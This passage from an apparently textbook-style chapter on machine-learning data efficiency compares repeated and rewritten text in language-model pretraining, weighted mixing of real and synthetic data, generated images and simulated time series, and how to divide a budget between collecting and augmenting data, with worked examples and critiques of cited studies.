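Under the formula, four passes over a text are equivalent to 3.7 times as much text, 16 passes to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes to more than 16 times as much. The formula cannot account for extra passes making a model worse, and it badly underestimated the loss of models that made 44 passes. Repetition is still valuable for languages with little text. With 100 million tokens, roughly what remains for Basque or Slovenian after filtering, the best models had 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and passes and less than half the loss.

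Later work found that the right number of passes depends on the model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured a repeated token's value as a fraction of a new one, the same way an added photograph's value was measured in the CINIC-10 experiments. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

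Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens and found that the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near four on web text. They argue that this difference explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Their own models were far smaller than the leading ones and trained without weight decay, which usually makes repetition less harmful.

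The effect of repetition also depends on its schedule and on the kind of text. Replaying the same block several times in a row was far worse than returning to it once per pass. Code tolerated fewer passes than prose in Chai and Xiong's experiments. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), mathematical text was fairly robust to repetition, while Wikipedia text became much less useful beyond two repeats.

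*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studied a different danger, repeating a small set of documents many times within otherwise fresh data. According to Chai and Xiong's description, the experiment repeated 10% of the tokens up to 20,000 times, and the damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. Teams should therefore remove accidental duplicates even if they plan to train on the whole dataset several times.

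### Altering and rewriting text

Software can augment text by varying how it splits words into tokens, so that the same sentence becomes a different sequence. Chai and Xiong found that this raised the loss slightly after four passes over the data and lowered it substantially after 16. As with strong crops of photographs, it helped only when training was long enough to overfit.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested masking or replacing random tokens, training models to predict text from right to left or fill in gaps, and having them predict tokens further ahead. Without these changes, the loss reached its lowest point early and then rose steadily. With them, training stayed productive for hundreds of passes over the data, and combining different kinds lowered the loss further.

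A language model can also rewrite whole documents. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) reported that this made pretraining about three times as fast. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested rewrites in the style of Wikipedia and as questions and answers. According to one later summary, it found speed-ups of five to ten times when about 30% of the training text was rewritten. These figures measure saved computation, not how much new text the rewriting replaces.

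In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on original text plus either repeats or up to 16 rewrites of each document. In their fit, both methods reach a ceiling that falls as models grow, and the ceiling for rewriting falls much faster. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting was significantly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was significantly better for models above about 190 million.

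Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, obtained much better results from rewriting. They gave models a tenth of the usual amount of text, 2 tokens per parameter, and trained a small language model to rewrite it. The rewriter earned rewards for good writing, for staying faithful to the source and for covering content that the model being trained had not yet learned. The average score on nine question-answering and reasoning tests was:

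| Model size | Repeated text | Original and rewritten text | As many tokens of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The 1.1-billion-parameter model did about as well when trained on 2.2 billion tokens of original text plus rewrites of it as when trained on 57 billion tokens of new text. This comparison can exaggerate the benefit of rewriting, because a model of this size usually needs only about 22 billion tokens and has nearly stopped improving by 57 billion.

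We can see where the two studies conflict by putting Yu and Xiong's model sizes and amounts of text into Qin and colleagues' formula. The second column is the ratio of the two methods' ceilings, meaning the most each could ever achieve.

| Model size | Rewriting relative to repetition, predicted by Qin and colleagues' fit | Rewriting relative to repetition, measured by Yu and Xiong |
|---|---|---|
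| 400 million parameters | About 3.1 times | 5.2 times |
| 1.1 billion | About 1.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion | About 0.8 times | 3.4 times |

They agree that rewriting is better for the smallest model. For the other two models, the prediction extrapolates beyond the largest model Qin and colleagues trained, so Yu and Xiong's measurements are more direct evidence.

The quality of the rewriter probably explains part of the remaining gap. Qin and colleagues prompted an ordinary small model to rewrite the documents. When Yu and Xiong did the same instead of using their trained rewriter, the advantage over repetition for their 400-million-parameter model fell from 5.2 times to 2.1 times. Only 35% of the untrained rewriter's question-and-answer rewrites were faithful to the source, compared with 96% after training.

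Another possible reason is that a rewriter adds outside knowledge. It was trained on far more text than the model trained on its rewrites, so the rewrites can contain facts that are missing from the original documents. Rewarding faithfulness limits this but cannot rule it out. Rewrites with such added facts are partly generated data.

Chai and Xiong also disagree with Qin and colleagues about repetition. Qin and colleagues find that repeated text loses value as the amount of text per parameter grows, while Chai and Xiong find that it gains value. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to method, because they read the value of repeats from measured curves, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula, which is unreliable where the learning curve is flat. A team planning several passes should therefore train small models on one and several passes over its own text before relying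 on either formula.

Rewritten documents are less varied than new ones. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words in equal amounts of text. Raw web pages had the most, followed by rewrites in which the model could change the content, and then by Wikipedia-style rephrasings.

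## Adding generated, simulated or borrowed data

Besides collecting more real examples or altering existing ones, a team can add cheap examples from elsewhere, either by generating them or by borrowing a similar dataset, such as scans from another hospital. Unlike altered copies, these examples can contain things the base set lacks. For instance, an image generator can produce a picture of a greyhound for a team that has no greyhound photos.

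The drawback is distribution shift, meaning that the added data may differ from the data the network will be used on. Generated pictures of greyhounds may differ from real ones in small ways, and another hospital's scanner may produce brighter pictures. Results so far have varied widely. Networks trained on simulated radio signals did badly in the field, while rewritten text helped small language models a great deal.

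### What slightly wrong data is worth

Suppose a team is measuring the temperature of a tank of water. Each reading from a good thermometer has a random error with a variance of 1, so the average of n readings has an expected squared error of 1/n. A cheap thermometer is equally noisy and also reads 0.1 degrees too high. Averaging more of its readings reduces the noise but not the 0.1-degree error. The average of m of these readings therefore has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 1/m, which never falls below 0.01, the expected squared error of 100 good readings.

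Now suppose the team has n good readings and adds m cheap ones. If it pools them all into one average, the squared error is

(m/(n + m))² · 0.01 + 1/(n + m)

The first term grows as the cheap readings take over. Alternatively, the team can average the two sets separately, then give the cheap average a weight α and the good average a weight 1 − α. The squared error is then

α² · (0.01 + 1/m) + (1 − α)²/n

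With the best α, this equals 1/(n + 1/(0.01 + 1/m)), so m cheap readings add as much as 1/(0.01 + 1/m) good ones, however many good ones the team already has. The table compares the two methods' gains or losses, measured in good readings.

| Cheap readings, m | Best weight | Pooled with 100 good readings | Pooled with 400 good readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 100 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
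| 400 | 80 | 19 | −133 |
| 900 | 90 | 10 | −220 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1 | −293 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | −300 |

With the best weight, the gain keeps rising but never passes 100. In general, the cap is one divided by the squared bias, so a thermometer that read 0.2 degrees too high would be worth at most 25 good readings. With pooling, the gain peaks at 33 and then disappears. The more good readings a team has, the fewer cheap ones it takes for pooling to do harm. With 400 good readings, pooling does harm once there are more than about 133 cheap ones, and an unlimited supply would make the result only as good as 100 good readings.

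At the best weight, each cheap reading counts 1/(1 + 0.01m) times as much as a good reading, where m is the number of cheap readings. This is a half when m is 100 and a tenth when m is 900.

### Weighted training

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, apply the same idea to training models. (They are a different team from the Jain and colleagues who proposed the piecewise power law.) Their training program minimises

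(1 − α) · (average loss on the real examples) + α · (average loss on the cheap examples)

plus any regularisation term the team normally uses. Setting α to m/(n + m) gives ordinary pooling. A team can get the same effect without changing the loss by drawing a share α of every batch from the cheap examples.

They also propose a scaling law that predicts the error for any α. Three quantities go into it, each an error on real test data, measured above the floor of the real learning curve:

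- R is the error of a model trained on the n real examples alone.
- S is the error of a model trained on the m cheap examples alone.
- S∞ is the level at which the learning curve for cheap examples flattens out.

With c as the exponent of the real learning curve, the error of the mixed model above the floor is approximately

α² · S∞ + [α² · (S − S∞)^(1/c) + (1 − α)² · R^(1/c)]^c

If c is 1, this reduces to the thermometer formula. To use it, a team follows these steps:

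1. Train on several amounts of real data alone and fit a power law, which gives the floor, the exponent c and R.
2. Train on several amounts of cheap data alone, test on real examples and fit a second power law, which gives S and S∞. Jain and colleagues say that a relatively small cheap sample is enough.
3. Put the numbers into the formula, try values of α from 0 to 1 and take the lowest predicted error.
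4. Repeat step 3 with larger values of m to see how much more cheap data would help.
5. Train the mixed model with a few weights around the predicted best and choose between them on real validation examples.

As an invented example, suppose a team has 1,000 real photographs and an exponent of 0.5. Its real-only model is 10 points above the floor. A model trained on its generated photographs alone is 15 points above the floor, and would still be 10 points above it with an unlimited supply. The formula gives:

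| Weight of the cheap data, α | Predicted error above the floor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 points |
| 0.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 15.0 |

The best weight, α, is about 0.4. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the error from 10 points to 7.9 without generated data would take about 1.6 times as many real photographs, so the generated photographs are worth about 590 real ones. An unlimited supply of generated photographs would lower the error to 7.5 points and be worth about 780 real photographs. If the team had 4,000 generated photographs and pooled them with the real ones, α would be 0.8 and the model would be worse than with no generated data.

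Jain and colleagues tested the law on several pairs of real and borrowed datasets. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, they used reviews from one film site as the real data and either reviews from another film site or book reviews as the borrowed data. To predict how long cancer patients would live without their disease progressing, they used 3,580 female patients as the real data and 3,640 male patients as the borrowed data. For image classification, they supplemented CIFAR-10 with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with it. They trained ten models for each combination of dataset sizes and weight, and the law matched the measured errors well for most combinations.

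Surprisingly, cheap data helped even when it was unrelated to the task. In one simulation, the rule behind the cheap data was as different from the real rule as the setup allowed, and training on the mixture still beat training on real data alone. The cheap data acted as a regulariser that kept the model from fitting the noise in the real examples. The effect is a version of Stein's paradox, a statistical result from the 1950s. When you estimate three or more averages at once, pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary point by the right amount lowers the expected total error.

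The promise holds only if α is chosen well. The thermometer formula assumes the team knows that the cheap thermometer is off by 0.1 degrees. When only a single number is being estimated, no way of choosing the weight from the data guarantees an improvement. For models with many parameters, choosing α on a real validation set works, but a very small set may lead to a bad choice. The law also assumes that the curves for real and cheap data have the same exponent. The exponents often differed somewhat, and Jain and colleagues then used the one for real data. Extrapolating S∞ has the same weakness as extrapolating any error floor, which Hoiem and colleagues found to be the least stable part of a fitted curve.

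### Learning curves for generated images

The most direct comparison of learning curves for real and generated data is *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers generated synthetic versions of ImageNet with three text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse, then trained vision transformers on these images alone and tested them on real photographs. Between 125,000 and 4 million images, the loss followed a power law, as it does with real photographs, but with a lower exponent. Even the best of 54 ways of generating the images scaled significantly worse than the real ImageNet. Beyond 4 million images the curve flattened, partly because the network was too small. A larger network kept roughly to the power law up to 8 million.

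The team's choice of prompts mattered a great deal, and prompts based on captions of real photographs gave more varied pictures than bare class names. The guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt, had to be lower than the usual default because high guidance gives clear but repetitive pictures. Some classes scaled badly with generated pictures because the generators could not draw the right object, while others scaled better than they did with real photographs.

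Networks trained on enough generated images did better than networks trained on ImageNet's real photographs at recognizing drawings and artistic versions of ImageNet objects, probably because ImageNet contains few drawings. Fan and colleagues recommend generated images mainly for tests that differ a lot from the training data and for teams with fewer than about 500,000 real ImageNet images, or 500 per class.

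They also trained CLIP models on up to 371 million captions. At every step, the mixed version randomly used either the real image or a generated one for each caption. The table gives the average accuracy on 15 datasets that the models had not trained on. The last column gives the exchange rate, interpolated from the scores of the models trained on real images.

| Captions | Generated only | Real only | Real and generated | Exchange rate |
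|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% | 1.8 |
| 4 million | 21.0% | 31.4% | 36.9% | 1.5 |
| 16 million | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% | 1.4 at most |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 1.4 at most |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% | Not measurable |

At the smallest dataset size, adding one generated image per caption helped as much as adding up to 80% more real data. The benefit was much smaller when real data was plentiful, with the gain falling from 6.6 points to 0.4.

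*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that newer image generators can produce worse training data, widening the gap with real images. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes with each of thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. They trained a ResNet-50 on each model's pictures and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts were class names, accuracy declined as the generators got newer, even though the newer models drew better pictures and followed prompts more closely.

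The main cause seems to be a loss of variety. Newer generators produce attractive pictures that resemble one another, so many real photographs have no similar generated picture. Fine texture also suffered more than overall shape. Networks given only scene depth came much closer to their real-data counterparts than networks given only tiny image patches. Detailed prompts, written by a language model from the real training photographs, improved accuracy, but a team short of real photographs would not have those descriptions. The comparison may be a little unfair to some models, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues used the same guidance scale for all of them and Fan and colleagues found that the best range differs by model.

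On other tasks, accuracy can keep rising with more generated data. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about scientific images, using pictures from a recent commercial generator. Accuracy rose from 43.9% with 50 generated examples to 46.1% with 1,400, with no sign of levelling off. The gain was slow, at about half a point per doubling of the data, and the experiment did not test 1,400 real images for comparison. Here the better generator did produce better training data, giving 58.1% accuracy against 57.1% with another generator's images.

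A team that needs pictures of ordinary things may do better to search for real ones than to generate them. According to Adamkiewicz and colleagues, an earlier study by Geng and others compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with photographs retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data. Training on the retrieved photographs consistently gave better results on real test data.

### How much to mix in

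Most teams pool their real data with generated, simulated or borrowed data and look for a good ratio. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) tried thirty ratios on one task, counting the branches of a canola plant in a photograph. They had 400 real training images and a simulator that grows virtual plants from a set of rules, and they trained a pretrained ResNet-18 five times at each ratio.

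Trained on real images alone, the network miscounted by 1.069 branches on average. The best ratio, seven simulated images to each real one, lowered the error to 0.988, a 7.6% improvement. Ratios from 7 to 18 did about as well, and ratios above about 22 did worse than real images alone. The same 288 test images were used to pick the best of thirty ratios, so the true improvement may be slightly smaller.

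The thermometer example predicts this rise and fall but not the ratios at which they occur. If pooling stops helping at 22 to 1, the formula gives a best ratio of about 1 to 1. A pretrained network learning a whole rule evidently tolerates far more added data than a simple average does.

The labels turned out to matter more than the ratio. Simulated plants had a different mix of branch counts from real ones. So Darvishpour and colleagues selected 18,000 simulated images, 45 for each real one, and changed only how often each count occurred:

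| Branch counts in the simulated images | Average miscount |
|---|---|
| No simulated images | 1.069 |
| Every count equally common | 1.700 |
| As in the real images | 0.942 |
| Nine tenths of the way from equal to real | 0.927 |
| As in the real images, smoothed so that neighbouring counts share examples | 0.912 |

At 45 to 1, well into the range that had been harmful, the mixture with matched labels did better than any ratio in the first experiment. Correcting one source of bias therefore let the network use more simulated data, but there was still a limit, because at 90 to 1 the best version was back up to 1.211. The results for the matched versions are probably a little too good, because the target mix was calculated from all 788 real images, including the test images. Calculating it from the training images alone would avoid this problem.

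Rules of thumb for the ratio of real to generated data vary just as much. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *IT-OSE* that NVIDIA trained driving models with two real examples for every generated one, while Microsoft used three to two for a language model. Both are far from the seven simulated images per real one that suited canola. A ratio that works for one generator and task is a poor guide to what will work for another.

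Two recent methods try to calculate in advance how much generated data to add. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) estimates the best ratio of generated to real data without fitting a scaling law. Sun and colleagues' method compares the model's error with an estimate of the lowest error the data allows, then calculates how many generated examples would close the gap. In tests on industrial sensor tasks, such as grading rice, it found the same amount as trying every option, with 84% less computing. It uses the test set error to decide whether more data is needed, so a team using it should substitute a validation set.

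Weighted training makes finding a ratio less urgent. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, adding more cheap examples never raised the error when α was well chosen, so a team can generate as many as it likes and tune only α.

### Checking whether the cheap data did anything

Many studies replace part of a real training set with generated examples and report that accuracy barely changes. This could mean that the generated examples are good substitutes, or that the remaining real examples were already enough on their own.

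Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, trained networks to spot air bubbles in the pipette tips of a laboratory robot that measures out liquids. Bubbles are rare, so the team used an image generator to edit real photographs of the tips, adding or removing bubbles and changing the colour and level of the liquid. They then removed bad results using a classifier and some human spot checks. They trained every network on 2,240 images and tested it on 480 real ones.

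| Generated share of the training set | Real images left | Test images classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,240 | 2 |
| 25% | 1,680 | 2 |
| 50% | 1,120 | 3 |
| 75% | 560 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 72 |

With a quarter of the training set generated, the network did no worse, and with three quarters generated it made only two more errors. But Liu and colleagues did not train a network on the 560 real images alone. Those images may have been enough by themselves, because the camera, the background and the position of the tip were always the same. The last row is the clearest test of the generated images. The network trained only on them made 36 times as many errors as the one trained on real images.

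A study that included the missing control had less encouraging results. Hutter-Mironovova (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned a pretrained object detector to find seven kinds of fruit, using 50 or 100 real photographs, up to 5,000 simulated images, or both. The real training photographs and one test set showed plastic fruit, while the other test set showed real fruit on a new background. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect detection.

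| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated | 0.974 | 0.747 |
| 50 real and 5,000 simulated | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| 100 real | 0.983 | 0.703 |
| 100 real and 1,000 simulated | 0.983 | 0.743 |
| 100 real and 5,000 simulated | 0.984 | 0.680 |
| 5,000 simulated | 0.656 | 0.510 |

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that simulated data can substantially reduce the need for labelled photographs. Fifty real photographs alone did as well as fifty combined with thousands of simulated ones. The only sizeable gain, from 0.703 to 0.743 on real fruit, vanished when the number of simulated images rose to 5,000. That gain could easily be chance, since there were only 100 test images and no repeated runs were reported. For a team planning to handle real fruit, it would have been more useful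 to test whether photographs of real fruit would close the gap to 0.98.

Training a generator can also require a large real dataset. Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, trained networks on 4,000 real images to grade three features of five-day-old embryos, then replaced a growing share of the images with generated ones. For one feature, replacing 20% lowered accuracy significantly. For the other two, images from some versions of the generator could replace 40% without a significant loss, but replacing 80% lowered every score significantly. With only five runs per setting, the significance tests may have missed some losses.

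They also found that adding generated images to all 4,000 real ones improved accuracy. But the generator was trained on 85,716 real embryo images, more than 20 times as many as the networks were. Some of the gain probably came from information in those images. A clinic with only 4,000 images could not build such a generator, though it could use the published one. If a clinic had 85,716 images, it should first try training its network on all of them.

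### Simulated time series

*Does Synthetic Data Help?* (Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson, 2026) examines how often synthetic data improves forecasting, using 4,218 training runs. The runs covered five kinds of network and seven public datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. The synthetic data came from formulas that imitate four common patterns: regular seasons with a trend, sudden changes of regime, slowly fading memory, and bursts of volatility. None of these signals was fitted to the dataset it supplemented.

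When all the real data was available, adding simulated series made forecasts worse in 67% of trials, but the outcome depended strongly on the network. The table shows how often simulated data helped and how much the squared error changed on average when the team added as much simulated data as real.

| Network | Trials that improved | Average change in error |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 71% | 1.6% lower |
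| TimesNet | 67% | 2.3% lower |
| SegRNN | – | 6.2% higher |
| PatchTST | – | 8.1% higher |
| DLinear | 7% | 19.2% higher |

Cazaux and colleagues suggest that iTransformer gains from simulated data because it compares variables with one another and so has more combinations to learn from. TimesNet separates a signal into its periodic patterns, so it benefits from seeing more of them. PatchTST and DLinear treat each variable separately, so the simulated data only introduces a mismatch with the real data.

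TimesNet trained on a tenth of the real weather data plus simulated series had an error of 0.2841, compared with 0.2850 when trained on all the real data. The 0.3% difference is about the typical variation between runs. With a quarter of the real data, the advantage was clearer, at 1.3%. But the reported results use the best of three mixing ratios, which favours the mixtures. Every model also trained for ten epochs, so those trained on mixtures got many more training steps than those trained on the reduced real data alone.

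Across all the datasets with reduced real data, adding simulated series beat training on the real data alone in only 4 of 16 cases for TimesNet and 3 of 16 for iTransformer. One reason may be the high ratio of simulated to real data. The amount of simulated data depended on the size of the original dataset, so networks given a tenth of the real data trained on between 5 and 20 simulated examples for each real one, with no weighting.

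The type of simulation and its timing also mattered. Averaged over all five networks, simulated seasonal series raised the error least, by 10.5%, and simulated regime changes raised it most, by 17.0%. Switching abruptly between simulated and real data during training raised the error by 24%, so Cazaux and colleagues advise changing the mixture gradually. Large general-purpose forecasters make better use of simulated series. One version of Amazon's Chronos-2 was trained only on simulated series and remained highly competitive. Generic patterns are more useful to a model that has to handle every kind of series than to one that forecasts only the weather.

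### When rendered pictures beat photographs

Real examples are not always closer to the target conditions than artificial ones. *SynGallery* (Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues, 2026) concerns an app that recognises paintings in the Metropolitan Museum of Art from visitors' photographs. The museum's studio photographs were taken from directly in front under even light, whereas visitors photograph the paintings from one side, in uneven light and sometimes through glass.

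The team hung each studio photograph in a virtual gallery with random walls, frames and lighting, and rendered it from five angles. The team then trained the same network on 12,403 images, either all studio photographs, all renders or a mixture, and tested it on 148 visitors' photographs. The score, out of 100, is higher when the network makes correct matches with high confidence.

| Training images | Score |
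|---|---|
| 12,403 studio photographs | 67.18 |
| 60% studio photographs, 40% renders | 71.97 |
| 20% studio photographs, 80% renders | 72.77 |
| 12,403 renders | 73.47 |
| 24,490 renders | 74.38 |
| 4,898 renders, all from the front | 68.55 |

A model trained on the renders recognised 111 of the 148 paintings, compared with 104 for one trained on the studio photographs. Adding the renders to the museum's full training set of 397,000 images also raised the score on a much larger test from 35.97 to 38.48.

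The renders worked better mainly because their viewing angles matched those of the visitors' photographs. When every render showed the painting from the front, most of the gain disappeared. That version also had fewer images, but a set of 14,694 renders from three angles scored 74.31, almost as much as the full set. The gain did not come from realism, since by a measure of overall appearance the renders were no closer to the visitors' photographs than the studio photographs were. Adding the blur, sensor noise and compression found in visitors' phone pictures lowered the score by up to 3.8 points. Blur probably destroys the brushwork that distinguishes one painting from another.

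The renders are technically augmented examples, made with a 3D program. They work partly because the painting itself is always real, so the result is weak evidence about pictures generated from a prompt. The team did not compare the renders with visitors' photographs of the same paintings, which it considered impractical to collect in large numbers.

A team can measure how much simulated or borrowed data makes up for a distribution shift by finding how many examples from the target conditions would work as well. In *Exploring the Potential of Synthetic Data to Replace Real Data*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a model that detects people in drone photographs. They trained it on 20, 50, 100 or 200 borrowed photographs from one collection, with and without simulated people, and tested it on four other collections. For each result, they calculated how many photographs from the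 test collection would have given the same performance. Adding simulated people raised that number in every case, but by very different amounts across the test collections, so a single figure for the value of simulated data would have misled teams working in other conditions.

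## Dividing a fixed budget between collecting and augmenting

Learning curves and exchange rates measure data in examples, but getting data takes money and time, so a team has to estimate both to choose between plans. Suppose the team with the leaf-disease app has 2,500 labelled photographs and is deciding how to spend its next few thousand dollars.

### What each option costs

Collecting real examples takes equipment, staff, labelling and waiting time. For radio signals, Clark and colleagues note that a team has to buy and configure transmitters and receivers and then record in real time, whereas software can produce many simulated signals in parallel. Recording where the system will operate also requires rugged mobile equipment and storage, and some conditions, such as electronic warfare, are impractical to record. Augmentation takes computing and the time of someone who knows which transformations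 keep the label correct. In the radio study, the capture took four months, and each set of augmented copies took two to four days.

Labelling alone can make up most of the cost. According to Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, outlining one object in a driving photograph takes 15 to 40 seconds, so 100,000 photographs could take the equivalent of 170 to 460 days. That range appears to assume 24-hour days and about ten objects per photograph, so one person working eight hours a day would need 510 to 1,380 working days.

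Liu and colleagues report costs for real and artificial images used to train a bubble detector, though the artificial images were generated rather than made by augmentation. Generating 3,600 images cost $68 and took about half an hour. They kept 3,022 after checks, at 2.25 cents each. Their laboratory robot took a real photograph about every 10 seconds, but it produced a bubble in only 46% of attempts, so each usable bubble photograph took about 21 seconds. The robot would need about 13 hours to match the number of images kept of tips with and without bubbles. Leaving aside the human checks, which both methods needed, the generated images were cheaper only if an hour of robot time was worth more than about $5. A network trained only on the generated images also made far more errors.

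Ordinary transformations are even cheaper. Most of the expense is in choosing and tuning them, and this grows little with the size of the dataset, while the cost of collection rises with every example.

### Three curves and a price

Suppose the leaf-app team has measured three learning curves on real validation photographs:

| Augmentation | Error with n real photographs | At n = 2,500 | At n = 10,000 |
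|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 + 3/√n | 10% | 7% |
| Strong | 0.05 + 1.5/√n | 8% | 6.5% |
| Weak | 0.04 + 2.5/√n | 9% | 6.5% |

Strong augmentation halves the part of the error that shrinks with more data, but raises the part that doesn't from 4% to 5%, because some of the augmented copies no longer look like real leaves. Weak augmentation reduces the first part by less and leaves the second at 4%.

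With 2,500 photographs, the strongly augmented model has an error of 8%. An unaugmented model would need 5,625 photographs to match it, so the exchange rate is 2.25. At 10,000 photographs the rate has fallen to 1.44, the same as for weak augmentation at every size. Beyond 22,500 photographs, strong augmentation gives a higher error than no augmentation.

The table gives the total number of real photographs needed for each target and the cost of buying those beyond the first 2,500, assuming each new photograph costs $2, including its label.

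| Target error | No augmentation | Strong augmentation | Weak augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5,625, $6,250 | 2,500, $0 | 3,906, $2,812 |
| 7% | 10,000, $15,000 | 5,625, $6,250 | 6,944, $8,889 |
| 6% | 22,500, $40,000 | 22,500, $40,000 | 15,625, $26,250 |
| 5% | 90,000, $175,000 | Never | 62,500, $120,000 |

The best augmentation depends on the target error rate. Strong augmentation is the cheapest way to reach 7%, but weak augmentation is cheaper for 6%, and strong augmentation cannot reach 5% however large the budget.

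The table leaves out the cost of augmentation. If choosing and tuning the transformations costs $1,500 in computing and expert time, reaching 7% with strong augmentation costs $7,750, about half the price of collecting alone. If the team photographs 50 leaves at each farm and visits two farms a day, the augmented plan takes about 32 working days, compared with 75 for collecting alone.

Augmentation reduces the number of photographs needed to reach 7% by 4,375, so the $1,500 spent on it pays off only if a photograph costs more than about 34 cents. A team that can download correctly labelled examples for a few cents each would probably do better to download them instead.

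With a fixed budget of $10,000 and no set target, the team should both buy photographs and augment. Spending everything on photographs gives an error of 7.5%, and augmenting without buying any gives 8%. Spending $1,500 on augmentation and the other $8,500 on photographs gives 6.8%.

### A rule for spending the money

Augmentation is usually the first thing to pay for, because it is cheap, quick and easy to undo. The order of work is then:

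1. Tune a few strengths of augmentation on the existing data, with an unaugmented model as a control.
2. Fit a learning curve to the best augmented model and use that curve to estimate what more real data would add.
3. Buy part of the data, for instance enough to double the dataset.
4. Compare strong, weak and no augmentation again on the larger dataset, keep the best and refit its curve.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the next batch costs more than the improvement is worth.

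Step 2 matters because augmentation changes how much additional photographs reduce the error. Growing the dataset from 2,500 to 3,500 photographs lowers the error by 0.93 points on the unaugmented curve but by only 0.46 points on the strongly augmented one. A team that augments its data but plans with the unaugmented curve would expect about twice the gain it gets.

Skipping step 4 can also be expensive. If the team keeps its strong augmentation all the way to 6%, it pays $40,000 for photographs instead of $26,250. The team cannot calculate the switching point of 10,000 in advance because it depends on the two error floors, which are hard to estimate from small datasets. If the team compares the augmentations again after each purchase, it doesn't have to guess this point.

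Each one-point reduction costs much more than the last, even with the best augmentation at each stage. Going from 8% to 7% costs $6,250, from 7% to 6% another $20,000, and from 6% to 5% another $93,750. Well before the last step, the team should ask whether a larger pretrained model, cleaner labels or a different kind of photograph would help more.

### New places before more of the same

The average price of $2 a photograph depends on how many are taken at each farm. Suppose a trip to a farm costs $60 and each photograph taken there costs 80 cents to take and label. With 50 photographs per farm, the average price is $2. Taking more at each farm would lower the average, but photographs from one farm share the same soil, light and plant variety.

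The formula that described altered copies of one photograph also gives a rough answer here. If ρ is the correlation between two photographs from the same farm, k of them are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1:

| Photographs per farm | Cost per photograph | Cost per independent photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12.80 | $17.92 |
| 25 | $3.20 | $10.88 |
| 50 | $2.00 | $11.80 |
| 200 | $1.10 | $22.99 |

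The cheapest photographs give the least value for their cost. The best number of photographs per farm is the square root of (trip cost × (1 − ρ))/(photograph cost × ρ), where ρ is the correlation between photographs from the same farm. This is about 26 here, and would be 15 if ρ were 0.25.

The clearest experiments on this choice come from imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task from recordings of people doing it. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. They varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations in the training data, then tested the robots in new places or with new objects. Scores improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects. When those were fixed, adding demonstrations helped at first and then stopped helping.

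Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair of a place and an object, or about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and collecting about 50 demonstrations in each, with one new object per place.

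Lin and colleagues tested this advice on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, with 32 pairs for each. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% of attempts at unplugging the charger. Other tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per pair, since Lin and colleagues expect the number to rise with the dexterity required. Their forecast that one of the earlier tasks would need 1,191 pairs for a nearly perfect score is less certain, because it extrapolates from at most 32 pairs using a power law with no error floor.

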